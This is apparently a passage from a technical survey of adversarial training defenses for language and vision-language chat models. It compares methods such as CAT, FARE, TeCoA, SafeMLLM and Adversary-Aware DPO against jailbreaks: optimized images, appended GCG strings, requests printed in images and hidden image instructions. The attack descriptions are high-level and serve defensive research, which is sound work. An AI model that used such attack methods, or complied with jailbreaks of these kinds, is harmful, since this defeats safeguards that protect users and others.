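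Fu and Wang (2026) carried out the broadest rerun of CAT in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They used a radius of 0.05 and 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

| Model | GCG success, original → CAT (%) | PAIR success, original → CAT (%) | Win rate, original → CAT (%) |
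|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

CAT lowered the success rates of both attacks on every model, which supports the original claim that robustness carries over from embeddings to text. These rates are averages over five attempts. But an attacker can try again, and if one success in five counts as a break, GCG still broke 31% of requests on Vicuna and 40% on Gemma.

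The loss of usefulness was much larger than Xhonneux and colleagues' benchmarks had suggested. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the cutoffs to preserve usefulness, and to 12% with the original cutoffs. Part of the loss may come from their setup, which used only 60 weight updates and adjusted different layers. They also had a rival method to promote. But a model that answers everything poorly will also answer harmful requests poorly, so a low attack success rate can reflect damage to the model as well as better refusals.

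### A theory of the transfer from embeddings to prompts

Fu and Wang also tried to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against changed prompts. They used a simplified model of in-context learning, in which a transformer works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

1. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Lambda$, and every label follows the same linear rule $y=w^\top x$. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples.
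2. The model is a single layer of attention without the usual nonlinearity. A trainable matrix $W$ first turns each $x_i$ into an embedding $Wx_i$.
3. During training, an adversary adds a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ to the embedding of every example, and the model learns to keep its worst-case squared error low.
4. At test time, a different adversary changes the last $M$ inputs themselves, each by at most $\rho$. This stands in for a jailbreak string at the end of a prompt.

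They couldn't solve the training problem exactly, so they replaced its loss with an upper bound and assumed a particular symmetric choice of starting weights. The trained model's answer then has a closed form:

$$\hat y_q=\frac1N\,YX^\top W^\top\Big(W\Gamma_N\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_q$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ collect the inputs and labels of the examples, and $\Gamma_N$ approaches $\Lambda$ as the number of examples grows.

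The term with $\epsilon^2$ sits exactly where ridge regression, a standard regularizer, puts its penalty. Its effect is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, many examples, and an embedding matrix that is a single number $\sigma$. The model's answer is then the correct answer multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma=1$, a radius of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.8 and a radius of 1 gives 0.5. The same factor scales the effect of the attacker's changes, so at a radius of 1 the attack has half as much influence, but the model's answer is also only half as large as it should be. In this toy model, regularization and protection are the same thing, and the protection holds even if the attack lies outside the training ball.

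For the general case, Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the average worst-case error $\mathcal R$ under the test-time attack:

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i(W)$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix. A longer or stronger attack raises the bound, and a larger training radius lowers it. Because the radius enters as a fourth power, it has little effect until it is comparable to the smallest singular value, up to constants hidden by the notation. Training also determines the singular values, which may change with the radius, so the formula doesn't strictly prove that a larger radius is always better.

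The bound's last term is a more serious weakness. In the proof, it is the constant $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, the average squared size of the correct answer. By Fu and Wang's definition of the error, a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero has an error of half that amount, so the bound is higher than this model's error at every radius. The bound shows how a larger radius can limit an attacker's influence, but it can't show that the resulting model is accurate.

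Fu and Wang's setting is also far from a chat model. They study linear regression with small shifts to Gaussian inputs, whereas a chat model has to refuse requests, and its attackers choose from a finite set of words. Two of their assumptions do fit a real word-embedding table. They point out that the table is a linear map if each word is a one-hot vector. Their requirement that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs also holds, since vocabularies are larger than embedding widths.

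The theory predicts that robustness should improve if the embedding table's singular values are neither very large nor very small. ER-CAT tests this on real models by adding a penalty on the variance of these singular values to CAT. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with nearly the same win rate. But on Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with little change in GCG's success rate.

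Even the good results are hard to attribute to the singular-value penalty. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and the smaller weight alone could preserve usefulness. Fu and Wang report no run with the smaller weight and no penalty. Changing the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 also had no consistent effect, which they suspect is because their optimizer rescales the gradients.

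## 2022–2026: Perturbing pixels while training on embeddings

A developer can perturb the pixels during training and use the embeddings only to measure the effect, rather than rely on protection in embedding space carrying over to images. The results indicate how much robustness to pixel attacks training can produce and how much clean accuracy is lost.

Most of this work concerns CLIP, because many chat models use its frozen image encoder and inherit its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) crafted adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, a chat model with the same image encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how closely its photo captions match captions written by people and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 to 25.5.

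### TeCoA: keeping the picture matched to its text

CLIP can classify images without labeled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns sentence $k$ into an embedding $t_k$. CLIP then picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding $g(x)$. Standard adversarial training on a classification task destroys this ability, and *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the damage to a broken match between image and text embeddings.

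Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, put the text into the training loss. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), solves

$$\min_g\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(g(z),\,t_{y_i})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(g(z),\,t_k)}}$$

Here $z$ is the perturbed image and $y_i$ is the correct class. The loss falls when the embedding of $z$ moves toward the text embedding of its own class and away from those of the other classes. PGD searches for $z$ in pixel space, and training updates only the image encoder.

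Mao and colleagues finetuned CLIP with a radius of 1/255 and two PGD steps. This raised average accuracy under attack by more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a small addition to its input. It worked better than finetuning when the loss contained no text, but worse when the loss included text.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the TeCoA loss. First, the only texts it uses are the class names of ImageNet, the training set, so nothing keeps the image embeddings correctly placed relative to other texts. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length. If the original encoder outputs (3, 4) for a picture and the finetuned one outputs (6, 8), the loss is the same for both. A chat model takes the vector itself as input, so doubling its length could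 disrupt the model's output.

### FARE: staying near the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues removed the text and the labels from the loss. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) compares the perturbed picture's embedding with the one that a fixed copy of the original encoder, $g_0$, gives the clean picture:

$$\min_g\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert g(z)-g_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

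For the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), this loss is 25. The maximum includes the unperturbed picture, so a small loss also means that clean embeddings have hardly moved. A developer can then swap the new encoder into a finished chat model without retraining the rest of the model.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small distance between embeddings limits the change in cosine similarity. They state the result for clean pictures, but the proof works for any two nonzero vectors, so it covers perturbed ones too. For any text embedding $t$,

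$$\big|\cos(g(z),t)-\cos(g_0(x),t)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\lVert g_0(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert g(z)-g_0(x)\rVert_2$$

Suppose the original image embedding has length 10 and no allowed pixel change moves it by more than 0.5. Its cosine similarity to each class's text embedding then changes by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 stays in first place. But training can't guarantee the 0.5 limit, because PGD may miss the worst pixel change.

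VILLA trains the layers after the encoder to tolerate feature changes within a ball, whereas FARE trains the encoder to narrow the range of features that pixel changes can produce. FARE therefore avoids the mismatch between the changes in the ball and those that pixels can produce.

FARE's loss covers only the class token, a single vector that summarizes the picture, but the chat model LLaVA uses the vectors for all the image patches, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that including every vector in the loss took more memory and didn't improve results. Because FARE doesn't directly train the vectors LLaVA uses to be robust, only tests on the chat model can confirm their robustness.

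### Clean and robust accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE and their own version of TeCoA on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten PGD steps and radii of 2/255 and 4/255. They estimate this took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used these settings for TeCoA because they work better than the original ones.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns show averages over 13 classification datasets other than ImageNet, and the last three show VQA accuracy when LLaVA-1.5 7B uses each encoder. The attacker has full access to the weights.

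| Encoder (training radius) | Classes, clean | Classes, attack at 2/255 | Classes, attack at 4/255 | VQA, clean | VQA, attack at 2/255 | VQA, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
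| FARE (4/255) | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

TeCoA and FARE both made LLaVA more robust to pixel attacks but less accurate on clean images. FARE's main advantage is that it reduces clean accuracy less. Under attack, the two methods score close to each other on VQA, where differences of about a point mean little because the attacks used only 500 images. On attacked COCO photographs, FARE at 4/255 scored higher than TeCoA on captioning (40.9 against 35.3).

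On ImageNet itself, TeCoA with the smaller radius raised clean accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%. Unlike VILLA's gains, this one has an obvious explanation other than the perturbations, since TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels and the original CLIP did not.

FARE also keeps embeddings close to the originals only for images like those it was trained on. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, CLIP's clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at 4/255 and to 22.5% with TeCoA.

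Schlarmann and colleagues also tested attacks that force LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 gradient steps per attempt. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP, even at a radius of 2/255. None succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255 against the encoders trained at 4/255. At 4/255, 2.0% of attempts succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and 3.3% against the TeCoA encoder trained at that radius. They conclude that such attacks "are no longer possible" with their encoder, which is too strong a claim for 150 attempts at small radii, but the improvement over the original CLIP is very large.

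### How this compares with VILLA

The VQA figures below for TeCoA and FARE are for LLaVA with encoders trained at 4/255.

| | VILLA | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the perturbation enters | Region features and word embeddings | Pixels | Pixels |
| Where the loss is measured | The model's final answer | Match between image embedding and class texts | Distance from the original image embedding |
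| Weights that training changes | Everything after the frozen detector | Image encoder | Image encoder |
| Gain | 0.8 points of clean VQA accuracy | VQA accuracy under a 4/255 attack rises from 0.0 to 31.7 | The same accuracy rises from 0.0 to 30.5 |
| Cost | At least three times the computation per update | 11.3 points of clean VQA accuracy | 6.2 points of clean VQA accuracy |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the models and baselines differ. But the results fit the view that VILLA mainly regularizes, since it raised clean VQA accuracy, while training that produced measurable robustness to pixel attacks lowered it by several points.

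### Does the tie to CLIP limit robustness?

Researchers have continued to refine FARE's constraint, which keeps the encoder close to its pretrained version. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adjusts the constraint for each image according to the pretrained text encoder's response. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that the constraint itself limits how robust a chat model can become.

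They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B around encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially without tying them to CLIP's image embeddings. Such an encoder can't just replace CLIP in a finished chat model, so they trained the connecting layer and the language model on top of it, following LLaVA's usual recipe. The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets. The attack has a radius of 8/255 and combines several runs of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

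| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G, adversarial pretraining on web images and text, then on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial pretraining on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
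| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the chat model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, beat FARE by 28.5 points on captioning attacked images and by 11.7 on answering questions about them. It also lost far less performance on clean images. Large-scale adversarial pretraining on images with text evidently reduces the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy but doesn't remove it, since the best model still answered only 30% of questions correctly under attack.

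The evidence that FARE's weakness comes from its constraint to stay close to CLIP is less convincing. FARE trained for two epochs on ImageNet, while the AdvXL encoders trained on web-scale data, so they differ in both the constraint and the training data. The ViT-B/16 also had no such constraint and did worse than FARE, though it's a smaller network. A clean test would train the same encoder on the same data with and without the constraint.

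The AdvXL encoders also depend on CLIP. Their pretraining used CLIP's frozen text encoder as the classifier, much as TeCoA does, which tied them to CLIP's text embeddings instead of its image embeddings. The case for large-scale training on images with text is stronger. Among the largest directly comparable encoders, AdvXLCLIP-H scored 44.2 on attacked captions, while AdvXL-H, which had further adversarial training on ImageNet, scored 32.9.

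### Training the layers behind the encoder

For the last row of the table, Malik and colleagues also trained the chat model itself on perturbed pixels. They used three PGD steps and a radius of 4/255, and sent the gradient through the whole model but updated only the connecting layer and the language model. With the robust encoder, this added 4.3 points on attacked questions and 1.9 on attacked captions.

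The same training failed with the original CLIP encoder. The captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the question-answering score from 54.5 to 36.5, and both scores were zero under the strongest attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that a model needs robust visual features before adversarially training its later layers can help.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether VILLA's design could stop pixel attacks, since VILLA also trains the layers behind a frozen image network. Malik and colleagues trained those layers on feature changes that real pixel changes produce, which should prepare them better than arbitrary feature changes of bounded size, but the training still didn't stop the attacks. Their model and task differ from VILLA's, and the attack radius was twice the training radius, so VILLA might still resist much weaker attacks.

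Finetuning the encoder during this stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the chat model's training damaged the robust features the encoder had learned in pretraining.

### Random noise when the model is in use

Malik and colleagues found a partial defense for LLaVA with the original CLIP that needs much less compute. Adding random noise to each image before the model processed it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and left performance on clean images largely intact.

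Their explanation is that adversarial images depend on a precise pattern that noise disrupts. As they increased the noise, the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, so noise could improve it only slightly.

An attacker who expects noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies of the image. Malik and colleagues ran this attack, and the defense still helped. However, they say the benefit does not extend to attackers with full access who adapt to the defense, so noise alone doesn't provide adversarial robustness in the strict sense. Warning the ordinary LLaVA in its text prompt that the image might be manipulated did little to help under the stronger attack.

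### What remains undefended on the text side

Pixel training leaves the text input as it was. Schlarmann and colleagues list this among their limitations, and their jailbreak experiment makes it concrete. They asked LLaVA 40 harmful questions, each with an image that an attacker had optimized to make the model comply:

| Radius of the image attack | Original CLIP | TeCoA (4/255) | FARE (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
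| 0 (no attack) | 12 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At 16/255, four times the training radius, the robust encoders prevented nearly all of the harmful answers that the image attack added. They did not reduce the dozen or so harmful answers that LLaVA gave without any attack on the image. Schlarmann and colleagues call the jailbreak results preliminary because stronger attacks may exist.

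Malik and colleagues' adversarial training of the chat model has the same gap. It updates the language model but perturbs only the image, so the model never trains against attacks that rewrite the request or append a string to it.

Jain and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in images, which the model follows as if the user had typed them. When the instructions are legible text, the attack doesn't depend on a tiny pixel change, so a training radius of 4/255 doesn't cover it. FARE may even preserve this vulnerability, because it trains the new encoder to represent a clean image as CLIP did, including any words in it.

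## 2025–2026: Embedding perturbations as a defense for multimodal chat models

Training an image encoder on perturbed pixels does not protect a chat model's text input, and CAT, the embedding-space training method for text models, uses no images. An attacker can target whichever input of a multimodal chat model is weaker. They can optimize an image until the model complies with a harmful request, append an optimized string to the request, or write the request in the image as legible text. In 2025, three groups trained chat models against image and text attacks together, and each presented its work as the first of its kind.

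### SafeMLLM: free vectors in place of an image and a suffix

The language model inside a multimodal chat model receives an image as a block of vectors before the request, and an appended string as another block after it. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao et al., 2025) introduces SafeMLLM, which replaces both blocks during adversarial training. It places eight free vectors before a harmful request and eight after it, then optimizes their values with gradient steps. The vectors don't have to match any picture or word.

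Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attack step takes four harmful requests and fills both blocks with the embeddings of random words. With the model's weights fixed, 40 gradient steps then change the blocks until the model tends to comply. The same two blocks have to work for all four requests.
2. The defense step holds the blocks fixed and updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. It also trains on four ordinary questions about images, which keeps the model useful.

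Let $p(c_n)$ be the probability that the model answers request $n$ with an opening that agrees to help, given both blocks, and $p(r_n)$ the probability of a refusal. The attack step minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{n}\left[\log p(c_n)+\lambda\log\frac{p(c_n)}{p(c_n)+p(r_n)}\right]$$

and the defense step minimizes the same expression with $c_n$ and $r_n$ swapped, plus the loss on the ordinary questions. The second term is the contrastive loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. It rewards the attack for making compliance more likely than refusal. Yin and colleagues found that simply pushing the refusal's probability down can produce meaningless text, which is no use as an attack.

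The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it needs the first term as well. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.09 in the defense step and the compliant opening 0.01. The contrastive loss is 0.105, and it doesn't change if both probabilities fall to a hundredth of those values. The first term penalizes that fall by rising from 2.41 to 7.01. When Yin and colleagues trained with the contrastive loss alone, both probabilities collapsed, and the models produced strings of word fragments.

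The image encoder stays frozen. Training changes only the language model and the small network that connects it to the encoder, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Training for 250 rounds on 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary image-question pairs takes about four hours on one GPU.

### Why free vectors reach further than a small ball

CAT's perturbed inputs have the form $E(x)+\delta$, where every vector in $\delta$ is short. Each of them contains exactly as many vectors as the request has tokens. SafeMLLM's inputs have the form

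$$\big[\,P_h,\;E(x),\;P_t\,\big],\qquad P_h,P_t\in\mathbb{R}^{8\times d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the embeddings. In a 7-billion-parameter model with $d=4096$, the two blocks add up to 65,536 free numbers. Any appended string of eight real tokens, which no ball around the request can contain, is one point in this set, because the free vectors could take the values of those tokens' embeddings. The free vectors can also take values that no word has, which matters because image vectors don't come from the word table.

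The set still doesn't contain most real attacks. LLaVA turns an image into 576 vectors, and the optimized strings in the tests were 32 tokens long. The free blocks that stand in for both have only eight vectors. The method assumes that eight unrestricted vectors can disturb the model about as much as several hundred that must come from an image encoder, and only tests on real images can confirm this.

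The search also covers much less than the allowed set. Yin and colleagues describe no projection step, so only the 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 limit how far it can move. If each step changed every number by at most 0.001, as a signed PGD step would, no number could end up more than 0.04 from its starting value. The search would then cover only the space near random words. Longer blocks improved protection at first, but protection got worse with 64 vectors on each side, which Yin and colleagues attribute to more difficult training. They chose eight to save computation.

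### Attack success on six models

Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The table gives average attack success rates in percent over all six models. For the first four attacks, the attacker could read the defended model's weights. R2D2 and CAT are the text-model defenses described earlier. Yin and colleagues applied them to each language model before attaching it to the image encoder.

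| Attack | What the attacker changes | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Image, optimized for compliant openings | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| VAA | Image, optimized for toxic text | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | Appended string | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Readable text added to the request | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | Request printed in an image | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
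| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful keywords in a generated image | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

CAT trains only on small perturbations of text embeddings, yet it cut the success rate of optimized images from 64.0% to 19.8%. Some of the protection evidently carries over to pixels, though unevenly, since MiniGPT-4 13B with CAT still complied half the time.

SafeMLLM trained the complete chat model, including the connecting network, with images among its ordinary questions, while CAT trained a language model that had never been attached to an image encoder. SafeMLLM's lead over CAT therefore doesn't prove that free vectors work better than perturbations confined to a ball. Training the complete model with CAT's ball would have been a fairer comparison.

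The next table gives results for each model. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognition, reading text and mathematics with 217 questions about images, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers.

| Model | ImgJP success, original | ImgJP success, SafeMLLM | MM-Vet, original | MM-Vet, SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 60 | 2 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 65 | 0 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 40 | 1 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
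| InstructBLIP 13B | 85 | 0 | 27.8 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 75 | 6 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59 | 0 | 36.0 | 37.8 |

The overall MM-Vet scores hardly changed or rose, so the models aren't simply refusing everything. However, the part of the score that measures reading text from images fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for InstructBLIP 7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 for MiniGPT-4 13B. A model that can't read a printed request can't comply with it, so worse reading might explain part of these two models' protection against FigStep. It can't explain the protection for LLaVA, whose reading scores held steady or rose slightly while FigStep's success rate fell from above 40% to zero.

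Including ordinary questions in training prevents over-refusal. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo's average grade for InstructBLIP 13B's answers to harmless questions fell from 7.34 to 1.97, and models refused even to count the sinks in a bathroom. Yin and colleagues don't test harmless requests that sound harmful, which were a weakness of R2D2 and, to a lesser extent, of CAT.

### What the ablations separate

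VLGuard, an earlier defense, finetunes LLaVA on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers, without any perturbation. It lowered FigStep's average success rate on the two LLaVA models from 43% to 1%, but ImgJP's only from 67% to 62%, and on the 7B model it raised ImgJP's from 75% to 88%. Ordinary safety training can stop attacks that don't adapt to the model, but it barely affects attacks optimized against the finished weights. VLGuard uses different training data from SafeMLLM, so it isn't an exact control.

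Yin and colleagues also removed parts of SafeMLLM in turn and attacked the 13B models with optimized images. The table gives ImgJP's success rate in percent.

| Version | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeMLLM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No vectors before the request | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| No vectors after the request | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No first loss term | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| No contrastive loss | 23 | 18 | 0 |

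The vectors before the request matter more, as one would expect for image attacks, since the image also comes before the request. But training with only the vectors after the request still cut the attack success rate on InstructBLIP from 85% to 23%, so perturbations in the text's position evidently give some protection against image attacks. Yin and colleagues ran these ablations only on image attacks, so it remains unclear how much the vectors after the request help against appended strings.

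The changes barely affect LLaVA, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the safety training of its language model, Vicuna 1.5. The ablations don't include a version with random vectors and no search, which would have shown how much the gradient steps contribute.

They also compared free vectors with two alternatives. One replaces the front block with a real image and perturbs its pixels. The other, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, perturbs the language model's hidden activations at several layers.

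| Perturbation in training | LLaVA 7B: ImgJP success | LLaVA 7B: seconds per round | LLaVA 13B: ImgJP success | LLaVA 13B: seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and vectors after the request | 5% | 84 | 0% | 264 |
| Hidden activations | 10% | 56 | 3% | 192 |
| Free vectors | 6% | 21 | 0% | 39 |

With 100 test requests, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The difference in speed is clear and comes from processing eight vectors per step instead of 576. For this attack, at least, perturbing real pixels gave no clear advantage over perturbing vectors that don't correspond to any image.

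That seems to contradict Malik and colleagues, who found that adversarial training behind LLaVA's original encoder failed to protect it, but the tasks differ. Their models had to describe a picture or answer questions about it, which requires information that the attack had destroyed in the encoder's output. To resist a jailbreak, a model only has to refuse, which it can do without seeing the picture correctly. SafeMLLM's frozen encoder is presumably as easy to fool as before, so nothing in Yin and colleagues' results suggests that their models would caption an attacked photograph correctly.

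### Adversary-Aware DPO: pixels against hidden activations

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, compared perturbations of pixels and hidden activations within one training method. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request. Here the preferred reply $y_p$ is safe and the rejected reply $y_r$ is harmful. DPO measures progress against a fixed reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$. With a perturbation $\delta^*$ of the image $x$ added, the loss is

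$$m=\log\frac{f_\theta(y_p\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_p\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number $m$ is large when the trained model favors the safe reply more strongly than the reference did. It has the same form as $h$ in CAPO, which uses a squared loss instead. PGD chooses $\delta^*$ to make the harmful reply as likely as possible.

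The perturbation can enter in two places, and Weng and colleagues tested each alone and both together:

- In the DPO loss, as in the formula.
- In the reference model, by first training it to give the safe reply under worst-case perturbations, with a second loss term on ordinary questions.

The latent version perturbs the language model's activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 instead of the pixels. Weng and colleagues trained on 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary ones. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The white-box attack uses the defended model's weights to optimize a separate image for each of 200 harmful requests. The next three columns are existing jailbreak tests that don't use the weights, and the third of these pairs text jailbreaks with images. All columns except MM-Vet are attack success rates in percent.

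| Training | White-box image attack | Prompts printed in images | Image-text jailbreaks | Text jailbreaks | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Perturbed loss, pixels | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Perturbed loss, latent | 31.5 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 28.9 |
| Robust reference, pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
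| Robust reference, latent | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| Both, pixels | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Both, latent | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 25.1 |

When the perturbation entered only the DPO loss, pixel perturbations reduced the number of successful attacks from 66 of 200 to 17. Latent perturbations left 63, about the same as ordinary DPO, and more than doubled the success of image-text jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues call this result "slightly negative" and suspect that the model overfitted to particular patterns in its activations.

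With an adversarially trained reference model, it hardly mattered whether the perturbations were applied to pixels or latents. The best pixel version allowed one successful attack and the best latent version allowed four, which are too few to tell the two apart. So latent perturbations can protect against attacks on pixels, but whether they do depends on the rest of the training.

### Other explanations for the gap

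The pixel versions have an advantage in this comparison because they trained on nearly the same attack as the white-box test, which also perturbs pixels. That can't fully explain why the latent loss failed, since it also did worse than the pixel loss against text jailbreaks, which neither version had trained on.

The size of the perturbations may also matter. Pixel and activation radii have no common scale, so one search may have been stronger than the other. One failed latent setting is weak evidence against latent perturbations in general, and Yin and colleagues' latent version, which perturbed the same four layers plus the embeddings, reduced attack success to 10% or less.

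The training settings also complicate any claim about the reference model. Weng and colleagues trained both ordinary DPO and the version with a perturbed loss for 10 epochs with $\beta=0.1$, so the fall from 33.0% to 8.5% is a fair measure of what pixel perturbations add. They trained the versions with a robust reference for 5 epochs with $\beta=0.01$. The gradient of the loss becomes small once $\beta m$ is large. $\sigma(\beta m)$ reaches 0.95 at $m\approx29$ when $\beta=0.1$ and at $m\approx294$ when $\beta=0.01$, so the smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move much further from its reference. A smaller $\beta$ also scales down the gradient, so the net effect could be in either direction. Weng and colleagues report no ordinary DPO run with 5 epochs and $\beta=0.01$.

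It's also unclear how much DPO contributes once the reference model is robust, because Weng and colleagues don't give attack results for that model. In standard DPO, the trained model starts as a copy of the reference. If theirs did too, it may have inherited most of its resistance from the first stage, which is plain adversarial training toward safe replies.

The details differ on a second model, LLaVA-1.6 7B. Under the white-box attack, the robust reference alone did no better than ordinary DPO (8.5% against 7.0%), the perturbed loss alone gave 3.5%, and both together gave 0.0%. Weng and colleagues used only pixel perturbations on this model, so only their LLaVA-1.5 results compare pixel and latent perturbations.

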